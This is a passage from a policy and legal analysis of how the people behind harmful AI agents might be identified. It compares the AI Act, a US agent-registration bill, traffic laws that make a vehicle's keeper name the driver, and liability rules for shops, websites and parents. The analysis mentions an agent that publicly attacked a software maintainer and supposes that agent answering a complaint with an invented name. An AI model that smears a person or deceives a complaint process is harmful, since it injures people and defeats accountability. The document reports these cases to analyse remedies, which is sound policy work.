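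These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act's logging rules would not have helped the rival hotel or Shambaugh in any case, because an agent that fills hotel rooms or contributes to a software library isn't high-risk under the Act. Even where the rules apply, the logs need not record who gave the agent its task, because their purpose is to help people monitor the system and notice when it becomes dangerous. The Act lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the logs must include who checked the results.

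### What the AI AGENT Act would add

The AI AGENT Act is the American bill that comes closest to creating a register of agents. Senator Mark Warner published it as a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051. It is mainly a competition bill, which would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on large online platforms (those with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month) and require those platforms to admit the agents.

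In return, agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, before their agents used the platforms' special interface. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, registration would keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) counts a user who runs an agent for themselves as a provider, so someone like MJ Rathbun's operator would have to register too. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves when they register. It would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration, unless an approved certification body did so instead.

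The draft also covers delegation, the user's grant of authority to the agent. The FTC would write rules to ensure that a platform can verify a request made on a user's behalf. The user could withdraw the agent's authority at any time. NIST, the federal standards agency, would identify or develop technical standards for checking an agent's identity and registration and for keeping auditable records of what it did.

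The draft doesn't require providers to link agents to the people who operate them, although CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that they would have to "link each AI agent to its human operator's identity". Platforms would verify the agent's identity, and could confirm that it is registered and has a user's permission without learning who the user is. CyberScoop may have inferred the link from the rules on verifiable delegation, which a regulator could conceivably implement that way. Registration would presumably record the names of people who run their own agents, but the draft doesn't specify what a registration must contain or whether the public could read it.

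The bill seems to have changed little on this point between June and July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same registration system in the introduced version, with standards for verifying an agent's identity, registration and actions. The firm mentions no duty to tie an agent to a named person.

The draft would not let an injured third party obtain the name either. The provider would have to keep real-time records of an agent's actions, but it would show them on request to the user, not to the third party. Under the draft's complaint procedure, only users, platforms and agents could complain to the FTC, and the rival hotel is none of these. A platform that denied an agent access would have to file a report, but personal information would be removed before the public could read it.

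The rival might still benefit indirectly, because the provider would have to keep records that the rival could subpoena. But the draft exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete, so a customer who had ordered false bookings could have the evidence erased before the rival noticed the bookings. This exemption is a serious weakness for tracing harm, though it makes sense in a bill meant to protect users from their agents.

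The registration rules would also miss many harmful agents. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act on a website as if they were the user. Somebody planning false bookings would have good reason to use one of these and not register. The rival's own booking page is also far too small to count as a large platform, although a big travel site might.

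The draft acknowledges that agents can harm businesses through fraud, misuse or honest mistakes. It would have the FTC set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing this, but it does not specify who should bear the loss. Tech Policy Press also noted that the privacy and security arrangements the June draft depended on did not yet exist. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee.

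### Plans in Britain and Australia

The UK's Information Commission, which enforces data-protection law, made enquiries about AI agents in October 2026. A regulator can compel a company to answer questions that it would ignore from a victim such as a hotel. But British law generally requires the Commission to keep what it learns about a person or business confidential, with an exception for court proceedings, so the victim may not learn the answer.

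Australia's government has been planning tougher AI rules since the Medicare breach, as Information Age reported in November. A duty to notify victims promptly would have helped the government more than a right to demand names.

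## How do rules that make a vehicle's keeper name the driver work?

Traffic police have faced something like the rival hotel's problem for decades. A speed camera photographs a number plate, which leads to the vehicle's keeper, the person or company responsible for it, but the photograph often doesn't show who was driving. Many countries therefore require the keeper to tell the police who the driver was, without the police having to go to court first. A host that runs agents for 10,000 customers somewhat resembles a company with a very large fleet of cars.

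### Section 172 step by step

In Britain the duty comes from section 172 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*. It applies when the police allege that a vehicle's driver committed one of a long list of offences, from speeding to manslaughter, and they don't have to prove the offence first.

1. The police require the keeper to identify the driver, usually by written notice. If the keeper is a company, the notice goes to its secretary or clerk.
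2. The keeper must give whatever information about the driver's identity the police require. Anyone else has a lesser duty, which is to pass on information they already have that may help identify the driver. A neighbour who saw who got into the car has to tell the police if they ask, but needn't make enquiries.
3. The keeper has 28 days, counting from the day the notice arrives. The Act excuses a late reply if the keeper answered as soon as was reasonably practicable, or if answering was not practicable at all.
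4. A keeper who doesn't name the driver commits an offence, but has a defence if they didn't know who was driving and could not have found out "with reasonable diligence". The keeper has to show this. A couple who shared the driving on a long trip might have to check receipts and phone records before saying they can't remember.
5. A company that relies on this defence must also show that it kept no record of who drove its vehicles, and that keeping none was reasonable.

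Because of the last rule, poor records alone don't excuse a company. A firm with one van might persuade a court that it didn't need a logbook, but a firm with forty shared cars probably could not. The police can also prosecute a director who agreed to the company's silence or caused it through neglect.

Section 172 is a free-standing duty to name. It doesn't make the keeper liable for the speeding, and paying the speeding fine doesn't release the keeper from answering. Only the police can use it, so a cyclist whom a driver has injured can't send a notice. (A later section covers the human-rights rulings on keepers who had to name themselves.)

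### Why silence has to cost more than the offence

The Highway Code's *Annex 5. Penalties* lists a maximum penalty of a £1,000 fine and six penalty points for a keeper who fails to identify the driver. A court may also ban the keeper from driving. Speeding carries three to six points, or three if the driver accepts a fixed penalty. A driver who collects twelve points within three years normally faces a ban.

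The penalty for not naming the driver has to be larger than the penalty for speeding because the keeper is often the driver. If it were smaller, a keeper who had been speeding would ignore the notice. Silence carried only three points when Ridyard's *Penalty shoot-out* (2006) described the new Road Safety Act, which increased the penalty. Before the increase, a keeper whose speeding deserved six points could get three instead by not replying. The police may also have no other way of identifying the driver, according to the law firm JMW's *Why Can Failure to Provide Driver Details for Speeding*.

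But the penalty for staying silent is the same however serious the offence. Staying silent adds twice as many points to a licence as a fixed penalty for speeding, and only as many as the worst speeding. A driver who has killed someone faces prison, so a £1,000 fine and six points give them no reason to answer. For crimes like this, the police have to rely on other evidence.

Companies are a further problem because they have no driving licence on which to put penalty points. The Sentencing Council's *Motoring offences appropriate for imposition of fine or discharge* notes that a limited company that fails to name a driver can only be fined. Directors convicted alongside their company don't get points either. A British company could therefore protect a driver by paying at most £1,000 each time, if it and its directors were willing to accept the convictions.

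### What companies did in Victoria

The Australian state of Victoria has better evidence on whether companies will pay to protect a driver. A company there that receives a camera fine can name the driver or pay a much larger fine than the driver would. The Road Safety Camera Commissioner's *Identification of Uninhibited Drivers* (2019) examines the records from July 2016 to June 2018, when a driver's fine was around A$300 and a company's around A$3,000. If the company named the driver, the authorities cancelled its fine and sent the driver the smaller one, along with demerit points. If the company paid, nobody received points.

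Companies failed to name the driver 53,845 times in the two years, or in about 2% of all the offences the cameras detected. In 4,280 of these cases, the driver would have lost their licence at once. The commissioner also found 274 vehicles with five or more offences for which a driver should have lost their licence, including one vehicle with 31. Drivers of 47 vehicles avoided at least 100 demerit points per vehicle, including 213 for one vehicle.

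These totals are slightly too high because the state's data included some fines it had later withdrawn. The commissioner asked three times for the exact number of withdrawn fines and never got it, but was confident it was small.

Some of these companies may not have known who was driving. When Victoria introduced the higher fines, critics said that small freight companies lacked the records to identify drivers quickly. But if poor records were the main reason, companies should have failed to name drivers about as often for serious offences as for minor ones. For ordinary offences that carried points, they left the driver unnamed in about 8% of cases involving heavy vehicles and 10% of those involving other vehicles. For offences that would have led to the loss of a licence, the rates were 29% and 43%. Badly run firms may also have faster drivers, which could explain a little of the gap, but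 a fourfold difference suggests that many companies knew who was driving and preferred to pay the fine. Companies also named the drivers of heavy vehicles more often than other drivers, which doesn't fit the complaint about freight companies.

A company that paid was in effect spending an extra A$2,700 to keep the driver's record clean. That is poor value if the driver would only get a few points, but cheap for a business owner who would otherwise be unable to drive for months. The commissioner's staff found that the vehicles included expensive European sports cars as well as work vehicles with toolboxes and company names on them. A later commissioner, Neville Taylor, wrote that some of those who benefited were executives with full private use of a company car.

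The fines have since risen, mainly with inflation. CarExpert's article on Taylor's 2022–23 report reported a company fine of A$3,846, and a possible A$23,077 for a company that fails to name a driver three or more times in a year. Fines Victoria's *Has your company received a traffic infringement for more than $3,000?* (2024) warns that the larger fine can apply even if the company has paid all the smaller ones.

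That would close most of the loophole if the state used it often. In the 2019 data, 730 vehicles had seven or more offences in two years with no named driver. That means at least four in one of those years, so nearly all the companies behind these vehicles would be over today's threshold. The commissioner thought officials weren't noticing when the same number plates kept coming up. Four years later, Taylor still described the loophole as open and said he would ask what had happened to the 2019 recommendations.

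### Penalties that a company can't simply pay

New South Wales also fines companies more than individuals, but it makes failing to name the driver a separate offence. According to Revenue NSW's *Fail to nominate fine*, a company's camera fine is five times an individual's, and falls to the individual amount once the company names the driver. A company that doesn't name anyone gets a second fine as well as the first. Repeat offenders can be taken to court and face a penalty of up to A$22,000, and the transport authority can suspend the vehicle's registration. A company with inadequate records has to show that it investigated thoroughly.

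The state's transport minister, Andrew Constance, told Fleet Auto News that companies were failing to name the driver in about 7,000 offences a year. He gave the figure when announcing the tougher penalties in 2021, so it describes the problem they were meant to solve and doesn't show whether they worked.

The Australian Capital Territory, which contains Canberra, relies less on financial penalties. Access Canberra's *Corporate infringements* describes a system of strikes. A company gets a strike when it pays a fine for an offence that carries demerit points. After a second strike, it receives a warning and a deadline for naming the driver. If it misses the deadline, the authorities suspend the vehicle's registration for six months, or until the company names the driver. If the company sells the car, the suspension moves to another of its vehicles.

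The Canberra rule is probably the better design. A rich company can treat A$3,000 as a business expense, but a suspension takes away the use of a car however rich the company is. The suspension also lasts until the company answers, so it still has a reason to name the driver after the deadline. In Victoria, a company can no longer name the driver once the fine reaches the final demand stage.

### France's duty to name since 2017

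France had a similar problem, because many companies paid their drivers' fines and the drivers kept their licence points. Since 1 January 2017, a company's legal representative has had to name whoever was driving when a camera recorded an offence. OPPBTP's *Article L121-6 du Code de la route* (2025) gives the representative 45 days from the sending or delivery of the notice to provide the driver's identity and address. Representatives are exempt if they can prove that someone stole the vehicle or copied its plate, or that another event beyond their control prevented them from naming the driver. The maximum fine for not answering is €750, or €1,500 if the driver's offence was a more serious crime.

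The rule greatly increased how often companies named the driver. According to ANTAI's *Rapport d'activité 2017*, the annual report of the agency that processes French camera fines, the naming rate for companies was 83% by the end of 2017, up 52 percentage points from about 31% in 2016.

The rule may also have slowed drivers down. Traffic notices to companies fell by 9.4% in 2017, while those to private individuals rose by 1.1%. This is fairly good evidence of deterrence, because both groups drove past the same cameras and only the company drivers faced a new rule. But ANTAI counted notices, not speeds, and some firms may have re-registered cars in their drivers' own names.

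The following years are harder to interpret because vandals disabled many cameras. The figures below come from ANTAI's *Rapport d'activité 2019* (2020), except the last column, which is the fourth column divided by the third.

| Year | All camera notices | First notices to companies | Notices for not naming the driver | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 17.0 million | 3,320,122 | 646,442 | 19% |
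| 2018 | 14.1 million | 2,689,308 | 528,967 | 20% |
| 2019 | 12.6 million | 2,467,848 | 374,811 | 15% |

Notices to companies and camera notices as a whole both fell by 26% between 2017 and 2019. The broken cameras could explain the entire fall in company notices, so these figures give no evidence that company drivers improved further after the first year. However, companies seem to have got better at naming drivers by 2019.

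That improvement may not have lasted. ANTAI's *Rapport d'activité 2024* (2025) reports about 301,000 notices for not naming a driver in 2024, 62.7% fewer than in 2023. That implies about 807,000 in 2023, a quarter more than in 2017, although the cameras produced about the same number of notices overall in both years. Companies may have become less willing to answer, or they may have been responsible for more of the offences.

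The sudden fall in 2024 happened because France stopped taking points from drivers who exceed the speed limit by less than 5 km/h, which also removed the duty to name them. Companies' behaviour played no part. The French authorities want the name mainly so that they can take points from the right person, and they are content for the company to pay when there are no points to take.

ANTAI also applies a 2020 ruling by France's highest court that if one company lends or rents a vehicle to another, the duty to name the driver passes to the second company. ANTAI's *Rapport d'activité 2023* (2025) describes this as "inheriting" the obligation. A leasing firm therefore only has to identify its customer, which then has to identify the driver.

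### The people who didn't name themselves

The French rule also punished many people who weren't hiding anything. A self-employed plumber whose van was registered to the business might pay a speeding fine, assuming that the authorities knew who had been driving. Some weeks later the plumber would receive a second fine, of €675, for not naming the driver. *Contravention pour non dénonciation et entreprises unipersonnelles* (2019), a written question from the MP Sandrine Le Feur to the interior minister, says that people who worked alone did not realise they had to report themselves. The fine could rise to €1,875 if they missed the deadline, and reminders didn't always arrive. In another question in the Assemblée nationale, a different MP mentioned a reduced rate of €450 for payment within 15 days and complained that ANTAI appeared to have rejected everyone who contested the fine.

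The minister replied that the vehicle register shows a company's name but not its size, so officials can't know that its director is the only possible driver. He added that the owner had chosen to register the van to a company, which brings obligations as well as advantages. He also thought the notice explained the procedure clearly enough.

In 2021 the government cut the fine to €135 for sole traders who had wrongly registered their vehicle as a company's, and let them cancel it by correcting the registration. The owner of a genuine one-person company still owes €675. A duty to name the person behind an AI agent could easily catch similar people, such as a freelancer who runs one agent through a business account and assumes the account already identifies them.

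### False names

A keeper who has to name someone may name the wrong person. In 2013 an English court jailed Chris Huhne, a former cabinet minister, and his ex-wife Vicky Pryce for eight months each, because she had accepted the penalty points for his speeding ten years earlier. Pryce had agreed to say that she was driving, but in France people have named strangers.

Most of the identity fraud that makes people lose licence points in France happens when someone names a driver on ANTAI's website, the interior ministry said in June 2025 in its reply to an MP's question (Bourgeaux, *Usurpation du numéro d'enregistrement préfectoral harmonisé (NEPH)*). The form requires a licence number, but the system matches only the name and date of birth against the national register of licences. Anyone who knows a stranger's name and date of birth can therefore make that person lose the points. The victim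 has to contest every offence separately. *Usurpation d'identité dans le cadre des infractions au code de la route*, a question from another MP, Rabault, claims that an algorithm initially processes 80% of contested fines without checking that the identity given matches a real licence.

The government decided in July 2023 to create a specific offence of fraudulent naming and to require a deposit from anyone who names a driver with a foreign licence. Both measures needed legislation, and in December 2025 Bourgeaux asked in *Usurpation d'identité* when the government would introduce it. ANTAI has meanwhile built tools to detect people who are repeatedly named as drivers.

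Under Victoria's simpler safeguard, the person a company names can reject the nomination, and the fine then goes back to the company. This protects an innocent person if they read the notice, and it gives the company a reason to name the right person. A host that had to name its customers would need a similar safeguard, since its records may contain only the name somebody typed when opening the account.

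### Fining the owner, whoever was driving

Some places avoid the need to identify the driver by fining the vehicle's keeper. In the Netherlands, the registered keeper owes the fine for most minor traffic offences, including ordinary speeding, whoever was driving. The few exceptions include cases where a thief was driving and the keeper could not reasonably have prevented the theft, or where a rental company can produce a short-term hire contract. New York City similarly fines the owner $50 for a speed-camera violation, without adding points to anyone's licence.

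This is much easier to run. The authorities need no reply from the keeper, so they don't have to punish silence or check whether a name is genuine. A company can recover the money from its driver or pay it, as it prefers, and the plumber with a van pays once. (A later section covers the economic case for making an employer pay.)

The fine has to be fairly small because the owner may be innocent, and it would be hard to justify taking away someone's licence for another person's driving. The disadvantage is that a rich and reckless driver can keep paying indefinitely. The companies in Victoria paid A$3,000 to keep points off a driver's licence. In New York, the car's owner pays $50 and the driver gets no points.

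Dutch law reflects this limit. Serious speeding falls outside the scheme and goes to prosecutors, and the owner must name the driver if a crime was committed and the driver is unknown. This division seems sensible because for a minor offence the authorities mostly want a payment, which they can get from the owner. They need the driver's name when they want to stop a particular person from driving or send them to prison.

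### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The police start with a visible number plate that is unique to one vehicle, whereas the rival hotel has only a shared network address. The duty would therefore have to cover what the host records as well as what it knows, and section 172 is a good model for this. A host that couldn't identify the customer would have to show that it was reasonable not to log which customer's agent sent which request. A business with 10,000 customers could hardly argue this, because its software can log this automatically.

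A car also has only one driver at a time, whereas several parties may have steered the hotel's agent, and perhaps none of them was giving it instructions when it made a false booking. French law requires the name of the natural person who was driving, and for an agent there may be no such person. The host can reliably name only the customer who controls the account. That customer is more like another keeper than a driver, and would in turn have to say who gave the agent its task.

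The French rule for rented vehicles shows how to pass a question along such a chain. The model provider could name the host, the host could name the hotel, and the hotel could name its manager. But two rounds of 45 days add up to three months, and evidence in the YouTube commenter's case suggested that Google deletes a closed account's data after about two. For agents, a duty to name would need much shorter deadlines or an immediate duty to preserve the records.

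Rules that count offences are harder to apply to AI agents because, unlike cars, agents can be copied, and traffic law has had little need to settle how to count offences by copies. A company needs many drivers and several months to collect many speeding fines, but one customer could start 300 copies of an agent and have each make a single false booking. Under a rule like Victoria's, with a heavier fine after three failures in a year, a host that couldn't identify this customer might pass the threshold within a minute. If the law counted all 300 bookings as one incident, a host could ignore some very large attacks before reaching the threshold.

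The most important difference is that nobody needs a licence to run an agent. France and the Australian states want a driver's name mainly because of licence points, and the hotel has nothing equivalent to lose. Knowing the hotel's name would still let the rival sue it and the travel site bar it. But if the rival only wants its £20,000, it could recover the money more easily from the host under a rule like the Dutch one.

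Victoria's experience suggests that if the host may pay a penalty instead of naming its customer, the size of the penalty matters a great deal. Suppose the law set a flat penalty of £2,000. The hotel gained £3,000 from the false bookings, so it could reimburse the host, stay anonymous and still be £1,000 better off. A penalty equal to the rival's loss would make the attack unprofitable. It might not deter someone who used an agent to smear a critic, because that person isn't after money and might gladly pay to stay anonymous.

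Canberra's suspensions come closest to a penalty that would work without a licence. A regulator could order the host to stop running the hotel's agents until the hotel said who had given them the task. This would hurt a business that depended on its agents. But the hotel could get around the order more easily than a banned driver could get a second licence, by opening an account with another host the same afternoon, under a different name if that host didn't check.

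## Which other laws tell an intermediary to name someone or be liable itself?

In Britain and France, a vehicle's keeper who won't name the driver faces a separate penalty for staying silent. Some other European laws can instead make an intermediary (a shop, website or parent) liable for the original harm. The EU requires online marketplaces to collect sellers' identities in advance. None of these laws was designed for AI agents or would directly help the rival hotel, but each is a possible model for the host.

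### Shops that sell defective products

Someone hurt by a faulty heater may not know who made it. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires the manufacturer to compensate them. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable too. If there is neither, the company that stores and dispatches the product is liable.

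A shop that only sold the heater is normally not liable. Article 8 makes it liable if the victim can't identify any of these businesses in the EU, asks the shop to name one, and gets no answer within a month. The shop can also answer by naming its own supplier, whom the victim can then ask the same question. This resembles the French rule for rented vehicles, except that a business that doesn't answer owes the victim full compensation.

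Online platforms where consumers buy from traders can face the same rule. The law firm Bird & Bird explains in *EU Revised Product Liability Directive 2024* that the rule applies only if the platform led average consumers to believe that it was the seller or controlled the seller.

The directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that had a similar rule and gave the shop "a reasonable time" to answer. The new directive also counts software as a product, so it can cover an AI agent that a company sells. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

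The rival hotel could not use it even if the hotel were in the EU, because only human beings can claim. They can claim only for injury, damaged property or lost data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. For example, a hotel guest could claim if a defective agent had deleted their holiday photos.

Even then, Article 8 would require the host to tell the guest which business supplied the agent, but not which customer gave it the task. If the host sold the agent under its own brand, it would count as the manufacturer and could not avoid liability by naming someone else.

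Two other parts of the directive would be more useful to an agent's victim. The three-year deadline for suing starts only when the victim knows, or should know, who is liable, although the right to compensation normally expires after ten years. This avoids much of the American problem of a deadline that passes before the plaintiff can identify a "John Doe" defendant. And if a defendant withholds evidence that it has to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a host that refused to produce its logs could lose much of its defence.

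### Websites that carry anonymous posts

Section 5 of the *Defamation Act 2013*, which applies in England and Wales, gives a website operator a defence if somebody else posted the defamatory statement. The operator can lose the defence if the victim doesn't know enough about the author to sue and the operator doesn't respond to the victim's complaint as *The Defamation (Operators of Websites) Regulations 2013* require.

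1. The operator forwards the complaint to the author within 48 hours, not counting weekends and bank holidays. If it has no private way to contact the author, it removes the post within the same 48 hours.
2. The author has until midnight on the fifth day after that to reply. An author who wants the post to stay up must give the operator a full name and postal address.
3. If the author does this, the post stays up. The operator passes the details on only if the author agrees or a court orders it to.
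4. If the author doesn't reply, agrees to removal or gives an obviously false name or address, the operator removes the post within 48 hours.

The operator can therefore keep its defence without naming anyone to the victim, as long as it gets a name on file or takes the post down. The government's *Guidance on Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 and Regulations* (2014) adds that the procedure is voluntary and an operator who ignores it may still have other defences.

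Suppose Scott Shambaugh had lived in England and complained to GitHub, which hosted MJ Rathbun's blog, on the day of the attack. If GitHub had forwarded the complaint at once, the deadline would have passed the day before the operator came forward. GitHub would have had to remove the post to keep this defence, and Shambaugh would still not have known the operator's name. The complaint might also have gone to an email account that only the agent read. The agent could have replied with an invented name and address, and the post would have stayed up if they looked plausible.

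The host in the hotel example doesn't run the website where the harm occurred, and false bookings aren't defamation. A similar rule for agents might require the host to forward the rival's complaint and let the customer choose between stopping the agent and giving their name. That would work quite well for an agent that was still making false bookings. If the agent had already finished, the customer could agree to stop it and remain anonymous, and the rival would still be £20,000 out of pocket.

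### Parents who know which child did it

German courts have dealt with a problem much like the shared network address. A record company that finds someone offering its music on a file-sharing network and traces the address to a household can sue the person named on the internet contract, but anyone in the home may have used the connection.

In the best-known case, a couple knew which of their three adult children had shared Rihanna's album *Loud* but refused to say. According to DW's *Germany rules parents must betray children in piracy cases*, they were told to pay €3,500, and the Federal Court of Justice ruled against them in March 2017. DW calls the sum a fine, but it consisted of damages and legal costs.

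The parents then complained to the Constitutional Court, which turned them down. *Constitutional complaint regarding disclosure of family internet usage in filesharing cases* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2019) explains that the constitution protects people from having to incriminate close relatives, so the parents could stay silent, but it doesn't protect them from losing the lawsuit as a result. The record company also had property rights, and it had no way to find out what had happened inside the home.

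"Must betray" is therefore a little too strong, since the parents could protect their child by paying. The rule comes from the ordinary law on civil evidence, so the holder of the internet contract has to explain what they know during the lawsuit, with no fixed deadline like the one month the shop has.

A parent or spouse who doesn't know who did it is in a better position. The Federal Court of Justice showed this in July 2017 in *Urheberrechtsverstoß durch Filesharing* (Bundesgerichtshof, 2017). A games company wanted €1,368 from a man whose connection someone had used to share a shooting game. He replied that his wife used the connection every day. He had asked her and she had denied sharing the game, and he had searched the household's computers without finding it. She then refused to testify. The company lost because the husband had identified a plausible alternative and the company couldn't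 prove he was responsible.

By analogy, a host that knew which customer's agent had made the false bookings would have to name that customer or pay the £20,000. A host that could only narrow the source down to twenty customers sharing an address might name all twenty and win, because the rival couldn't prove which of them was responsible.

### Marketplaces that must know their sellers

Article 30 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a marketplace where consumers buy from traders to obtain each trader's name, contact details, identity document, payment account and any company registration number before the trader can sell there. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable, for instance against official registers. If the details later look wrong and the trader doesn't correct them, the marketplace must suspend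 the trader.

A marketplace that breaks these rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It doesn't automatically owe a victim compensation for what the trader did, so Article 30 is closer to an identity check than to a name-or-pay rule. (A later section covers identity checks outside marketplaces.)

The host rents agents to businesses and doesn't run a marketplace for consumers, so Article 30 wouldn't apply to it. The article would apply to a large travel site, which would have to verify both hotels as sellers of rooms but not the people who book them. The site could have the dishonest hotel's company number on file and still not know that this hotel's agent had made the false bookings.

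### How the four laws compare

| Law | What must the intermediary find out? | Does giving a name end its liability? | What if the name leads nowhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective products (EU) | Enough to answer within a month, with no excuse for not knowing | Yes, if it only distributed the product | A real but insolvent business is enough |
| Defamation (England and Wales) | Only what the author tells it | Yes, unless it acted with malice | The defence survives unless the details were obviously false |
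| File-sharing (Germany) | What reasonable inquiries would show | Usually, because the claimant must then prove who did it | A plausible suspect is enough |
| Marketplaces (EU) | Traders' identities, with reasonable checks | The duty doesn't depend on liability for the harm | The marketplace has complied if it made its best efforts |

The laws differ most in how they treat an intermediary that doesn't know who was responsible. A shop that has lost its invoices has to pay, however hard it searches for them. A German parent who makes reasonable inquiries and learns nothing usually pays nothing, but one who finds out which child did it and won't name them has to pay. *Auswirkungen des aktuellen „Filesharing“-Urteils des EuGH auf das Telemediengesetz* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2018), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, says that ignorance, unusually,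 seems to protect people from punishment here, and that most people in this position probably won't know who was responsible.

That would give a host a bad incentive, because it could avoid liability by not keeping logs. But a German court might well be stricter with a business. The Bundesgerichtshof held that a private person need not record how a spouse uses the internet, and in an earlier case it relied on the special protection of marriage and the family. A host has no such relationship with 10,000 paying customers. Still, the rule for shops is simpler and gives the host a clear reason to keep records, because it would be liable whenever it couldn't name the customer.

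Whether naming the customer should release the host depends on what the host did. The product rules draw this line quite well, since a shop that only passed the product along can avoid liability by naming someone, but the manufacturer can't. The European Union directive also doesn't let a liable company pay less because a third party contributed to the harm. On the same principle, a host that wrote the instructions for a "fill your rooms" agent would still owe the rival £20,000 after naming the customer, and would itself have to recover the money from the customer.

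False names are harder to deal with. Under the English rules, a website doesn't have to check the author's details, and it keeps its defence even if the victim later proves them false, according to the *Guidance on Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 and Regulations*. A host under such a rule could pass on whatever name the customer gave when opening the account. A made-up hotel company with a real street address would probably satisfy the rule.

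EU law requires more than a bare name in file-sharing cases. A man named Strotzer said that his parents also had access to his internet connection, but gave no details of when or how they used it. In 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that national courts can't let someone escape liability this way if the copyright owner is left with no effective means of finding out who was responsible. The German parliament's researchers thought that Strotzer would probably have won if he had said more about his parents' internet use. A host would similarly have to give the rival something to investigate, such as the times when each customer's agent was running.

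The product rules have a stronger safeguard against useless names. A shop has to name either a responsible business in the EU or its own supplier. If it buys directly from a factory in China, it is probably the importer and is liable anyway. A victim who asks each supplier in turn should therefore reach a liable EU business, though it may have no money. A similar rule for agents could release the host only if it named a customer whom the rival could realistically sue. Hosts would then be more careful about foreign customers, and some would probably turn them away.

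### Why intermediaries may disclose or remove too much

The main objection to such rules is that they give the intermediary little reason to care whether a complaint is true. Suppose the hotel pays its host £100 a month. If the host thinks there is a 2% chance of having to pay the rival £20,000, withholding the name costs it £400 on average, or four months of the hotel's fees. Handing over the name costs it almost nothing unless the hotel leaves. A business that had suffered no harm could therefore complain just to find out which competitors were using agents.

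The danger with anonymous posts is that website operators will remove true statements. For example, a nurse might write under a pseudonym about poor care at a clinic. If the clinic complains while she is on holiday and she misses the message, the operator takes the post down after five days without having to judge whether she was right. The operator could leave the post up because it believed her, but it would lose the section 5 defence. The incentive to remove posts is clear, but there seems to be little independent evidence of how often this happens or how much lawful material is lost.

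The English rules handle disclosure better than removal. If the nurse replies in time, her post can stay up and she can stay anonymous, because the website can't give the clinic her details without her consent or a court order. A similar rule would suit the host, which could confirm that it had the customer's name and address but withhold them until a judge had looked at the rival's evidence. The rival would still have to pay for a court application.

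Shops have less reason to disclose too much. A shop that ignores a request for a name is liable only if the victim proves that the product was defective and caused the harm. If name-or-pay rules for agents worked this way, a host that doubted the rival's account could withhold its customer's name and contest the claim in court. Product rules also harm privacy less, because they reveal the name of a business that sold something, which is seldom secret.

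Marketplaces have to show shoppers a trader's name and contact details, but not the trader's identity document or bank account. They can give the identity document and bank details to third parties only where the law requires it, and must delete them six months after the trader leaves. Traders can challenge a suspension. Most small marketplaces are exempt.

Among other safeguards, Germany lets families stay silent at their own expense and doesn't require them to monitor one another. It has also had to limit intermediary liability more generally. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, courts used to hold people who offered Wi-Fi responsible for what others did on it, even if the providers had done nothing wrong. Parliament largely ended this liability in 2017 because it was discouraging people from offering open Wi-Fi. Copyright owners who have no other remedy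 can now ask the provider to block access to the material, but they generally can't make an innocent provider pay.

The old Wi-Fi liability was harsher than a name-or-pay rule, since a café owner couldn't necessarily escape it by naming a customer. But café owners seldom knew who the customer was, so the difference may have been small in practice. If small hosts owed £20,000 whenever they lost track of a customer, they could react the same way and leave the business to large companies that can afford better records.

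## When should the deployer simply pay?

A legislature could make the host pay whenever an agent it runs causes harm, without the option of naming the principal instead. Employers are already in roughly this position. If a courier runs over a cyclist on a delivery round, the cyclist can claim from the courier's employer, however carefully the firm chose and trained its drivers. The employer usually has more money than the driver, and the cyclist can sometimes win without knowing which driver was responsible.

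### What makes an employer liable

Vicarious liability requires the wrongdoer to be an employee or something very like one, and hiring an independent contractor isn't normally enough. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that American courts tell employees from contractors by looking at the contract and at how much control the hirer exercises. English courts ask a similar question. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays was not liable for assaults that a doctor had allegedly committed while examining its job applicants, because the doctor was in business on his own account.

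The employee must also have done wrong in the course of the job, which lawyers call the scope of employment. English courts ask how closely the wrong was connected with the work the employer had authorised. Two Supreme Court cases against the supermarket chain Morrisons illustrate this test. Morrisons lost in 2016, after a petrol-station attendant attacked a customer who had asked him a question. It won in 2020, after an auditor published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company, even though he had the data through his job.

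If the hotel's night manager told the agent to make false bookings to bring in more guests, the hotel would probably have to pay for the harm. The host would not, because it doesn't employ the manager.

The agent can't take the manager's place in this argument, because it isn't a legal person. Gabison and Xian add that a principal-agent relationship requires both parties to agree, and current AI agents can't genuinely agree to anything. A legislature could still make deployers liable as if they were employers, but it would need a substitute for the scope test, because software has no off-duty hours.

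### How the law reaches deployers anyway

A deployer can be liable for its own carelessness. Gabison and Xian distinguish negligent selection (choosing an agent without checking that it suits the task) from negligent supervision (failing to watch it afterwards). They expect courts to treat it as negligent supervision if an agent hands part of its task to a second agent that turns out to be unsuitable.

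The host would reply that it only supplied a tool. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer, which generally isn't liable for a stabbing because the criminal made an independent decision. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be before its developer or deployer was liable for misuse. A host that sells a "fill your rooms" agent therefore gets much less protection from this argument than one that runs whatever its customers upload.

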